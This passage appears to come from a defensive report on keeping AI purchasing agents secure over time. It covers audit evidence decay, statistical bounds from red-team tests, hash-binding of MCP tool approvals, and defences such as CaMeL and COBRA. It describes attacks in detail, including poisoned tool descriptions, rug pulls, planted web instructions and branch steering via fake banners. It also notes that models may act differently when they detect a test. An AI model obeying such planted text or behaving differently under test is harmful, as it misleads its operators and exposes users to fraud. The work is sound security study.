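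*Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating agents, uses the term "evidence decay" for cases where a system was once acceptable, but its circumstances have changed and the same claim about it is no longer justified. It names three common causes: changes in memory or retrieved text, in tools and their interfaces, and in the environment or workload. Only 14 of the 262 papers were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, compared with 105 about whether agents behave well in the first place.

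Some audited agents go wrong because the audit has become outdated, and others because its evidence was never good enough.

| Why the audit failed | In the purchasing agent | Was the weakness there on day 0? | Would the same audit find it on day 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The configuration changed | On day 5, the lookup's owner adds instructions to its description | No | Often, if the firm tests the deployed agent |
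| Nobody tested the harmful input | The agent pays for the toner page's invented licence | Yes | No |
| A component behaved differently under test | The lookup gives the auditor correct account numbers and gives customers false ones | Yes | No |

A sound audit goes out of date only when the configuration changes. The agent would have paid for the licence on day 0 if somebody had shown it the toner page. If the fraudster doesn't publish the page until day 6, the firm's danger increases that day, which may look like decay, but the agent's weakness stays the same. Similarly, a more capable attacker who appears in month three increases the danger without making the agent weaker. Gemini 4 Argon didn't become easier to fool when Kurakin and colleagues used a better attacker.

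The model itself can behave differently during a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Kaur argues that running more tests then barely helps, because each one measures only how the model behaves when it suspects a test. The same is true of a website that serves one page to scanners and another to agents.

The distinction determines what a firm should do after a failure. More frequent audits help when the configuration has changed, but they would miss the same problem again if nobody had tested the harmful input. *Beyond Component Testing* similarly argues that evidence has to be fresh, but that fresh evidence can still be invalid. For example, an audit done this morning using only invoices doesn't show how the agent will handle toner pages.

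### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the firm improves its day-0 audit by sending the purchasing agent 300 doctored invoices instead of 60, and the agent makes no wrong payments. Assume for now that the attacks are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another.

If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the chance that it survives all 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

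$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The firm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on at most about 1% of such attacks. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as $3/n$ when none of $n$ patients had a side effect and $n$ is more than 30. It adds that seeing no side effects doesn't show that a drug has none. The 6.0% bound for 60 invoices came from a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious and would give 1.2% here.

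Now suppose that the true rate is 1% and the agent receives one attack a day. The chance of at least one success in 30 days is

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

or 26%. With ten attacks a day, it would be 95%.

The 26% assumes the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible, and the true rate could be far lower. The agent may also face far fewer attacks, and at one a year the chance of a loss in that year would be 1%. But at one attack a day, even a test of 300 attacks without a failure can't rule out a one-in-four chance of a loss within a month. To rule out a chance above 1%, the firm would need almost 9,000 tests without a failure.

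Real tests are rarely independent. If the auditors wrote 12 attacks and made 25 variants of each, they could predict much of how the agent would respond to the other 24 variants of an attack from its response to one. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants in each group and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are. With 25 variants and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The bound rises to roughly 3.3%, and the chance of a loss in 30 days to about 64%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation.

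A tester who revises each invoice in light of the last changes the count even more, because 300 such invoices make up only one adaptive trial. To run 300 independent adaptive trials, the firm would have to start from scratch 300 times, with different testers or at least no shared notes.

Dependence between attacks can also make the monthly figure too high. In the graphical test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, presumably because some attacks nearly always work and others almost never do.

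The 1% bound applies only to attacks like the 300 in the test, so it no longer holds if an attacker studies the agent and looks for a different kind of attack. Kaur's general rule is that a clean result on one set of inputs does not limit the failure rate on another set unless there is reason to think the two are alike. MetaSecAlign's 2% was accurate for the fixed attacks but did not predict the result for the adaptive ones. An attacker who finds an invoice that works can also send it again the next day, so each day's attempt is no longer an independent draw with a 1% chance of success.

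The bound also stops applying if somebody replaces a tool that the result depended on. The agent that processed the 300 invoices used the old supplier lookup. The firm has run no tests on an agent with a new lookup, so that agent's failure rate could be anything up to 100%. The new lookup may well be as good as the old one, but the firm would need evidence from outside the audit to show that.

### What the audit still supports

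Some of what the firm learned on day 0 still holds after the lookup is replaced. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the parts it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence that relied on the changed part. Replacing the lookup would cancel the invoice tests, which depend on it, but not a test showing that the harness rejects every payment above 200 euros, whatever the model requests.

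Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that help to certify aircraft. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a manufacturer can reuse such a tool without qualifying it again if its version, requirements and operating environment, among other things, are unchanged. If something has changed, reuse depends on whether the change affects the certification goal that the tool's output supports. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise proposes treating an agent's evaluation as a description of the agent at one point in time.

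On that basis, the purchasing firm can still make this claim on day 7, provided that its 300 attacks really were independent:

> On day 0, the agent faced 300 invoice attacks of the recorded kinds and made no wrong payment. It ran with the recorded model, harness, instructions, tools, packages, memory and permissions. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on such attacks under the test conditions was at most about 1%. The result applies to the agent now only if every part it depends on still behaves as it did in the test, and only to attacks like the ones tested.

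## Tying an approval to the exact version that was checked

Content binding ensures that an agent's parts are still the ones somebody audited. An approval is valid only for the exact content checked, and it lapses as soon as that content changes.

### Record, compare, withdraw

Take the supplier lookup's definition, meaning the name, description, inputs and hints that its server sends to the harness. The firm can bind its approval to this text as follows:

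1. On day 0, an engineer reads the definition and approves it. The harness computes a cryptographic hash of the text and stores it with the approval, somewhere the agent can't write.
2. Whenever the harness fetches the tool list again, it computes the hash of the new copy and compares it with the stored one.
3. If the hashes match, the approval stands. If they differ, the harness hides the tool from the model and asks for a new approval, preferably showing what changed.

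The harness has to compute the hash itself, because a malicious server could send new text with the old hash. It also has to use the copy it checked, because the server could change the text before a second download.

If the description was already poisoned on day 0 and the engineer missed it, binding the approval to that version preserves the poisoned text. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for a product that controls MCP traffic, therefore requires an administrator to approve each new hash. It rejects the easier option, accepting whatever version arrives first, as a security risk.

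### Packages and lock files

Programmers already use content binding for packages. A lock file usually stores a hash of each package along with its version. If the firm installs from its lock file and the registry sends a different file, the hashes don't match and the installation stops. The check also covers indirect dependencies, which nobody at the firm chose.

The hash has to cover the whole package, because an attacker may change only one part of it, such as the install script in the Cline release. Even a hash of the whole package doesn't cover code that the package fetches later. Shen and colleagues describe an MCP server that loads its main code from an outside host when it runs. Someone who breaks into that host can replace the code without changing the package on the user's computer.

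Package hashes also don't help with remote servers, which run on their owners' computers and give users no file to hash. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted the servers in the official MCP registry on July 14 and August 22, 2026. The share that were remote-only rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, overtaking the share that users can only install locally. Afsar points out that two counts don't establish a trend.

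### What signatures and provenance records add

A stored hash only lets the firm detect that a version is new, but a digital signature can show who released it. The publisher signs each release with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. The attackers who put altered copies of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace had broken into Cursor's systems and had no known access to Anthropic's keys, so a check for Anthropic's signature should have stopped those copies.

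A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from. PyPI (2026) displays one for version 2.3.0 of mcp, a kit for writing MCP software in Python. The record ties the file's hash to a named publisher and carries a signature from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. A change in how a package is usually published can be a warning, as the manual upload was in the Mastra attack.

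Neither a signature nor a provenance record shows that the content is safe. The harmful change to postmark-mcp came from its own developer, so a signature on the altered version would have been valid. The infected TanStack packages carried valid provenance records. An honest publisher can also sign a package with a flaw that nobody has noticed. The firm gets the most from these methods by using signatures to reject impostors and hashes to stay on a version until somebody has checked the next one.

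### ETDI: signed tool definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, which adds signatures and content binding to MCP. A tool's provider signs the definition, which includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The harness rejects the tool if the signature is invalid. Otherwise, it compares the definition with the one the user approved. It asks for approval again if the version number is higher, or if the number is the same but the hash differs, which suggests tampering. If the server presents an older version, the harness allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on the firm's policy.

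An attacker who steals the provider's secret key can sign anything, and a dishonest provider already has the key. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate rug pulls with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server code so that the tool also uploads the user's financial files, but keeps the version number at 1.0. ETDI would catch this only if the signed definition changed too. The definition can include a hash of the server's interface specification, but that specification describes which requests the server accepts, not what it does with them.

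MCP has not adopted ETDI or any other scheme for signing tool definitions. No such scheme appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, or in the project's late-November list of accepted and final proposals. A narrower proposal, under which servers would publish a hash of every tool, was still open on May 1, when MCP Hangar decided to build it without waiting.

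Several people have built or proposed something similar outside the protocol:

- PyPI's *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* offers ETDI as a separate package for developers who want it.
- Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, submitted a scheme with signed tool definitions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and renewed the draft in August. Anyone can submit such a draft, so this doesn't mean that the organisation supports it.
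- *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system in production use that admits only servers with a signed clearance and only the tools on a list. It can't yet revoke a clearance or check how fresh it is, so it lacks a way to carry out the third step of content binding.

A harness can compare tool definitions without any change to MCP, but few seem to. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined eight MCP products at the end of September, including developer kits, applications and a scanner. They found none that prompted for approval again when an approved tool began to accept new inputs, though they couldn't determine what Cursor and Claude Desktop do. VS Code attaches the approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the inputs change.

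A firm can add its own check that a tool still matches the approved version. *mcpseal*, a free program on PyPI, hashes the name, description and inputs of every approved tool, saves the hashes in a file modelled on a lock file, and blocks a tool if its description or inputs change. Those fields do not include the tool's hints, and a false read-only hint was enough to mislead most agents in Lee and colleagues' WebMCP tests.

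Often there is no approval to tie to a version. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that can call them. In a weighted 60.7% of the pairings, the default settings allowed the call without approval.

### Skills

A harness can also hash each file in a skill. An extension to MCP that became final this year lets a server deliver skills together with a hash of every file. Arcade, a company that sells software for managing agents' tools, reports that a harness called fast-agent refuses any file that doesn't match its hash. But the server supplies both the file and the hash, so a match shows only that the file arrived intact. To check that it is the file an engineer reviewed, the firm using the skill has to compare the file's hash with one it saved at the time of the review.

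Arcade likes the extension because a change on the server immediately reaches every connected agent, but a rug pull would reach them the same way. When OpenAI began supporting the extension in August, it stored a copy of each skill at submission and gave users that copy, so later changes on the server didn't reach them. Neither approach covers the refund rules that the VAT skill fetches from its author's website, because that page isn't in the skill's folder.

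### How fast registry entries change

Content binding creates work whenever approved content changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured how often content changes in the official MCP registry, using 120 observations from April 30 to July 28, 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers in that time, and the study covers 19,099 servers in all. Bharti hashed each server's whole registry entry and, separately, its description.

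On a typical day, 1.465% of the entries changed. If every server had that chance of changing each day, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 0.358$$

or 35.8%. When Bharti followed the same servers for 30 days, only 11.9% of them changed, a third of the prediction. The error grows over longer periods.

| Period | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured: any change to the entry | Measured: changed description |
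|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The prediction fails because some servers change much more often than others. Imagine a registry of 1,000 servers with 15 changes a day. If the changes fall on servers at random, about 36% of the servers will have changed after a month, but if the same 15 servers change every day, only 1.5% will have. The real registry is somewhere in between. Among the servers observed often enough to judge, three quarters never changed during the study, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all the changes.

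The 30-day figure is the most reliable because three separate 30-day periods gave similar results of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure is based on overlapping groups of servers from the registry's early days, when it was smaller, and Bharti treats it as a weak trend.

An average lifetime is little use for deciding when to recheck a particular server. The compounded figure implies that half the entries will be out of date after about 47 days, but repeating every check that often would waste effort on most servers and be far too late for the busiest ones.

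### Rechecking the servers that change most

A few servers make most of the changes, but rechecking only those would have missed most of the servers that changed later in Bharti's study. Bharti ranked the servers by how many times their descriptions changed in the first part of the study, then looked at which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, four times as many as rechecking a random 5%.

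Past changes help predict future ones. Among servers present from the start, 13.8% of those that had changed their description in the first half of the study did so again in the second half, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their description. A ranking based on past changes therefore had nearly all of them in its top 5% and could not distinguish between the servers below that point.

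A ranking also can't include servers that haven't arrived yet. These made up about half of the servers whose descriptions later changed, so the policy caught only around 10% of the total. New servers change more often than old ones.

Bharti instead recommends comparing hashes and rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes. By the end of the study, this would have meant about 39 rechecks a day for the whole registry. Bharti would also check every entry regularly to catch new servers and anything else the hash comparison missed, which takes about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly and 630 if done monthly.

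The study also found outdated approvals in use. Bharti runs a scanner that judges registry descriptions and publishes its verdicts. Of 18,543 live verdicts, 747 (4.0%) referred to text that was no longer published. In 368 cases, the description had changed after the scan. In the other 379, the verdict was out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have caught almost none of them.

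Bharti had first counted 781, but 34 of these were false alarms. The scanner removed surrounding spaces before hashing a description, and the later check did not. Comparing hashes works only if the text is prepared in exactly the same way both times.

The study's main limit is that it observed only registry text, not live tools. A registry description is a blurb of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that the harness gives the model, and it shows nothing about the server's code. The supplier lookup's owner could poison every tool on the server without changing the registry entry, and the study would still count the lookup among the three quarters that never changed. The 11.9% is therefore a rate of change in published text and can't be used to estimate how long a security check stays valid.

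### Most changes are maintenance

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers for *MCPEvol-Bench*, a benchmark from July, and compared each server's first tools with its latest. Developers had modified or removed 54.6% of the initial tools (32.5% modified and 22.1% removed). This figure can't be compared with Bharti's 11.9%, because it covers tools over each server's whole history, while Bharti's covers servers over 30 days.

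Liu and colleagues did not look for malice, but the common changes were routine software maintenance, such as rewording a description, adding a tool or adjusting an input. Confirmed attacks are rare, so nearly all of the 54.6% probably involved no harmful intent.

Honest changes to an agent's tools can still make it behave differently from how it did in the audit. The researchers had a language model update 123 servers in ways they had seen developers make updates, then ran agents on the old and new versions. GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks with the updated tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. A firm whose approval lapses after a routine update may have good reason to test the agent again, even if it trusts the developer.

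### Prompts that people stop reading

A harness that asks for approval after every change will ask often. Ameur and colleagues calculated how often, using 604 releases of 39 MCP servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. The counts below cover only tools that already existed and leave out 907 new tools, which the harness would also ask about under every rule.

| When the harness asks again | Prompts | What it accepts without asking |
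|---|---|---|
| After any change to the definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| After any change to the inputs | 1,197 | The same, and poisoned descriptions |
| When the tool may accept something it didn't before (*SchemaCaps*) | 645 | The same, and new behaviour that comes with narrower inputs |
| When old calls stop working | 617 | Poisoned descriptions, new behaviour, and most new inputs |

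The strictest rule would trigger about two and a half prompts per server per month. With ten servers, somebody would have to read a changed definition almost every day.

The last rule is one a programmer might choose, but an update can leave old calls working and still introduce a risk. Version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands, added an optional input for choosing the program that interprets a command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one interpreter may not hold in another. Ameur and colleagues found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an input with this kind of power, such as one that controls where data goes or which project the tool acts on. Their own rule catches these changes with only 28 more approval prompts.

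The *SchemaCaps* rule reduces prompts by ignoring descriptions. Of the 2,004 prompts under the strictest rule, 807 were for changes to a description or title alone, so dropping them saves a lot of interruptions. But ignoring descriptions leaves a serious gap for the attacks in this field. The random-fact tool that tried to forward a user's WhatsApp messages changed only its description. A harness could use *SchemaCaps* for inputs and compare descriptions separately, though this would bring back most of those 807 prompts.

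Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 prompts could lead users to approve changes without reading them, though they didn't test this on users. An employee who has approved dozens of reworded descriptions will probably approve a poisoned one too. The firm could have an engineer review changed definitions in batches, but the agent couldn't use the changed tools until then.

### Frozen versions and delayed updates

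The firm could avoid most of these prompts for installed software by refusing all updates. It would then keep the flaws that later versions fix, as the ClawHub skills that rely on outdated packages do. Frozen software can also stop working. Liu and colleagues couldn't use real old versions in their benchmark because so many failed after web addresses went dead or the software they depended on changed.

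A compromise is to wait a few days after an update is published before installing it, which some package managers can do automatically. A three-day delay would have kept out the poisoned versions of Cline and the Claude Code extension, which were gone within half a day. It would also have given npm time to remove the infected TanStack packages.

The delay works only if somebody else finds the problem first. It would have done little against PromptMink, which went on for months. It also leaves known flaws open for three more days, while attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. The firm could let urgent security fixes skip the wait, but somebody would have to judge each exception, because attackers also present malware as an urgent update, as they did with the google-workspace skill.

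How long a firm should wait before installing an update depends on whether malicious updates or unpatched flaws are the greater danger to it. A purchasing agent that opens strangers' invoices needs fixes to its invoice reader quickly, because anyone can send it a file that exploits a flaw. A fix for a package that never handles outside text can usually wait.

### Remote servers and web pages

When a tool runs on its owner's computers, the firm can tie its approval to the tool's description but not to its code. OpenAI's app review had the same gap. According to a reply in the company's developer forum, under *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, ChatGPT locks an app's list of tools when the developer submits it, but every call still goes to the developer's live server, so the developer can change what a tool does without changing its reviewed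 description. Ameur and colleagues staged this kind of change with a test server, and it got past every rule they tried, including the one that requires approval again after any change to the tool's definition.

According to *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), the MCP registry also doesn't let anyone alter a published version's entry, and it requires a server's version number to change whenever its behaviour does. For a remote server, the second rule depends on the owner's honesty, because customers can't check whether the owner has followed it.

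Reviewing every server change would be slow. In another forum thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer complains of waiting almost two months for a small bug fix that didn't affect the tool definitions. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a faster process for its plugin directory, in which eligible server changes go live after automated checks. That saves developers the wait, but users then depend on what those checks can detect.

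Open web content can't be frozen if the agent needs it to be current. The purchasing agent has to see today's toner prices, and a hash of yesterday's page would no longer match whenever a price changed. The firm could save a reviewed copy of a page that ought to stay the same, such as a supplier's ordering instructions, and give the agent that copy. But a search can return a new page for which nobody has recorded a hash. The agent will read such pages unchecked, so the firm's protection depends on what the agent can do after reading them.

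## Limiting what hostile text can make an agent do

Developers have four main ways to protect an agent that reads unchecked pages. They can train the model to give strangers' text less authority, filter the text before the model reads it, design the agent so that the text can't choose its actions, or limit which actions the agent may take.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Trainers can teach a model to weigh an instruction by its source. They give it a user's request and a web page containing a planted instruction, then reward answers that complete the request and ignore the planted instruction. After enough examples, the model should rank the developer's rules above the user's wishes, and both above anything on a web page. A purchasing agent trained this way would be more likely to ignore an instruction planted in the licence paragraph of a web page about toner.

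This defence works in any harness and lets the agent keep all its tools, but it only makes the agent less likely to obey hostile text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that defences based on a model's learned behaviour give no hard guarantee. A strong enough attacker succeeded even against Gemini 4 Argon.

Ranking instructions by authority also does little against a false price or other text that contains no instructions. If an employee tells the agent to follow a supplier's ordering instructions, those instructions then carry the employee's authority.

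### Filtering the text first

A filter changes what the main model reads without changing the model itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one called DataFilter, a separately trained model that receives the user's request and the untrusted text. It deletes hostile instructions and keeps what the task needs. Simpler methods mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's task after it.

Another detector, MELON, checks the agent's actions instead of the wording of the text it reads. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) explains that MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the page probably caused it. This works well for agents that call named tools, but it is hard to use on an agent that operates a live desktop, because it's difficult to tell what a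 click is for and the detector can't recreate the same desktop for the second run. MELON might also miss the toner fraud, since an agent that can't see the request to buy toner has no reason to pay a licence fee.

Filters are easy to add and replace, but most are models judging text, so hostile text can fool them too. In Amazon's tests of task tampering, a filter stopped most attacks that made open demands but let through about two thirds of the successful attacks that misrepresented the current situation.

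### CaMeL: a plan the page can't change

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, so that the one choosing actions never reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on that idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. For the request to reorder toner, CaMeL might produce this plan:

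```
pages   = web_search("printer toner price")
offer   = quarantined_model("Find the cheapest offer", pages)
account = supplier_lookup(offer.shop)
pay(offer.shop, account, offer.price)
```

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the plan before anyone has fetched a page.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the search and stores the pages. The planning model never sees them.
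3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the pages. It has no tools and can only return a shop and a price in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value inherits the labels of whatever it depends on. The account number is therefore labelled as coming from the lookup and from the web, because a web page supplied the shop's name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the firm's policy, a short function that examines the call, its inputs and their labels, then allows or blocks it.

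Suppose the policy allows a payment only if the shop is on the approved list, the account number came from the lookup, and the amount is at most 200 euros. The fraudster's licence paragraph still reaches the quarantined model and may fool it completely. But the plan contains one payment, and nothing on the page can add another. If the quarantined model returns the fraudster's shop, the interpreter blocks the payment because that shop isn't approved.

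The labels can also help prevent leaks. If the agent's notes on other suppliers are labelled as readable only by the firm, a policy can stop the interpreter from putting them into a web search.

The fraudster can still influence the values. A hidden sentence on an approved supplier's page could make the quarantined model report 44 euros instead of 40, and the policy would allow it. If an intruder has changed an account number in the supplier lookup, the payment goes to the intruder even though every label is correct, because the firm chose to trust the lookup. The planning model also reads the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description can affect the plan unless the firm has tied its approval to the description's exact wording.

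Peters-Gill and colleagues report that in the original tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than marking untrusted text, repeating the task or limiting the agent's tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Part of that drop occurs because the planner plans without seeing the tools' output, so it needs the format of each output in advance. It also has trouble when the untrusted text determines the steps, as when an employee asks the agent to do whatever a supplier's email requires.

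### CaMeL's successors in 2026

CaMeL protects one agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can fail when several agents work together. They had a coordinating agent get job applicants' details from a database agent, summarise them, and ask a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. All three agents used CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database was carried into the summary, and the messaging agent's planner treated it as part of the request. The messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outsider.

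Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives instructions and data separate channels between agents, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. They tested it with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
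| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from two old models. These attacks failed against GPT-5.5 even without multi-CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might succeed. Multi-CaMeL's zero attack success rates are therefore a weaker argument for it than the way it achieves them, which doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

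On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 was 13.4 points, which a firm would still notice. The separate channels lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because the plan has to cover screens that the planner is never shown. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner or a login page. The quarantined model then identifies which situation has occurred. This design, CaMeL-NOVA, kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

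Foerster and colleagues also found an attack on it, which they call branch steering. The attacker plants a false observation that sends the agent down a branch its own plan already contains. In one test, they disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner. The plan included a step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's plan uses a second supplier when the first is out of stock, a false "out of stock" notice is enough to redirect the order.

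Branch steering can work even though the quarantined model returns only a yes or a no. FIDES, another 2025 system that separates the models and labels data, has an option to let such small values past its policies on the grounds that their influence is limited. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES's own evaluation left this option off. That seems wise, since a single yes can decide who gets an order.

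Zingrillo and colleagues tried branch steering in 74 set-ups. It succeeded 87.8% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA and 90.5% against an ordinary agent, which shows that a fixed plan alone hardly helps against false observations. CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's data policies, so these figures don't show how the full system would do on tasks where a firm can write good policies.

Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, which sets limits for each branch before the agent reads anything. The limits can cover which sites the agent contacts, which operations it performs there and which values it sends. COBRA checks the web request that a click triggers, because the same click might open a preview or confirm a transfer. If only an untrusted page could settle whether the user would want an action, COBRA asks the user before starting. In the stock example, it would ask the employee whether the second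 supplier is acceptable.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its creators' benchmark and kept 97% of its usefulness on harmless tasks. When the creators switched off the protection that each attack targeted, 174 of the 199 succeeded, so the attacks were not weak. A defence tends to score better on a benchmark that its own team designed alongside it, but COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks on four previously published benchmarks. It can't establish whether a branch's condition is true, and it doesn't count operations, so it could allow ten payments when the user wanted one.

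*CaMeLoT*, another successor to CaMeL, checks the whole plan before any tool runs, for example to confirm that no untrusted value can determine a payment's recipient or amount. If the check fails, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries again. *SPA* (2026), also a successor, keeps the labels on data from one request to the next. With such a design, a false note that the purchasing agent saved from a web page on Monday would still be labelled as web text on Friday.

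### Permissions, isolation and approval

A firm can also restrict an agent without analysing any text, by setting a limit like the 200-euro one or removing tools that a task doesn't need. Shaw tested a control that worked out which tools the user's request needed and gave the model only those. With GPT-5.6-terra, one of 43 attacks had succeeded without the control, and the control stopped it with little effect on legitimate work. A second model that judged each call against the user's request stopped no additional attacks and raised the share of harmless tasks that failed to 11.5%. A stricter check isn't always safer, though one successful attack is too few to rank these defences.

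Isolation limits what a component can reach. The firm could run the invoice reader in a sandbox with no network connection and no access to the payment key. A poisoned version could still swap account numbers in the text it extracts, but it couldn't send the key to anyone.

Human approval is useful for the few actions that an agent can't undo, if the person sees the facts that matter. An employee who is asked only to approve a payment of 150 euros to a supplier has little information to judge it by. If the request adds "this account number differs from the last one we paid", the employee has a reason to call the supplier. The harness can compare the account numbers without a model.

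### What each defence leaves open

The table applies the defences to four attacks on the purchasing agent, assuming that the firm uses one defence at a time.

| Defence | A page demands a 4-euro fee | A page gives a false price | The lookup returns a fraudster's account | A package steals the payment key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank sources | Usually stops it | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
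| Filter | Usually stops it | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| CaMeL | Stops the extra payment | Helps only if a policy covers prices | No effect if the firm trusts the lookup | No effect |
| 200-euro limit in the harness | No effect | Caps the loss | Caps each loss | No effect, because the thief doesn't use the harness |
| Sandbox around the package | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it if the key is out of reach |

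Checking against the firm's record of past payments can catch false bank details, because these seldom change, but it works less well for prices.

Defences that govern the model's decisions can't stop the theft in the last column. Chu gives a general reason, sketching a proof that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another.

### When a limit outlasts a change in the agent

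Suppose that on day 7 a planted instruction takes over the purchasing agent, or the provider replaces its model with a worse one, and the agent requests a payment of 5,000 euros. The harness rejects the payment because it exceeds the 200-euro limit, just as it would have on day 0. The harness makes this check without the model, so a change in the model's behaviour can't affect it. The firm can test the limit by sending requests that exceed it directly to the harness.

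The limit fails if somebody compromises the software that enforces it. Shaw explicitly assumes in the tests that the defence layer is intact, which is a large assumption for many agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published source-code flaws in OpenClaw, the agent that the poisoned Cline release installed. In such agents, the permission check, the skill loader and the part that runs tools all have the same full access to the user's machine, so a fault in one can undermine the others. For example, a permission check is useless if the loader has already run a skill's set-up code.

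An ordinary code scan would miss most such flaws. Two standard sets of scanning rules found 21.7% and 13.8% of the 217 flaws that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing. Rules written for agents raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%, but they also produced many false alarms on live code.

A limit is harder to bypass when a system outside the agent's harness enforces it. If a firm's bank rejects payments above 200 euros from the account the agent uses, the limit holds even against a thief who has the payment key and pays without going through the harness.

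A limit also fails if the actions it permits can do enough harm. Fifty permitted payments of 150 euros add up to 7,500 euros. A daily spending limit would cap that loss, and a fixed list of payees would make theft harder. But the firm has to think of each restriction in advance, and each will sometimes block a legitimate purchase.

### The Binance theft

The theft of about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how much broad access can cost, though nobody has described it as a prompt injection. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In September an engineer looking for a new job downloaded a coding test containing malware from a fake employer. On October 20 the attackers used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet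 developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transactions, and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's report is preliminary and doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. The orders came from intruders, whom a model trained to rank its sources might have treated as legitimate users.

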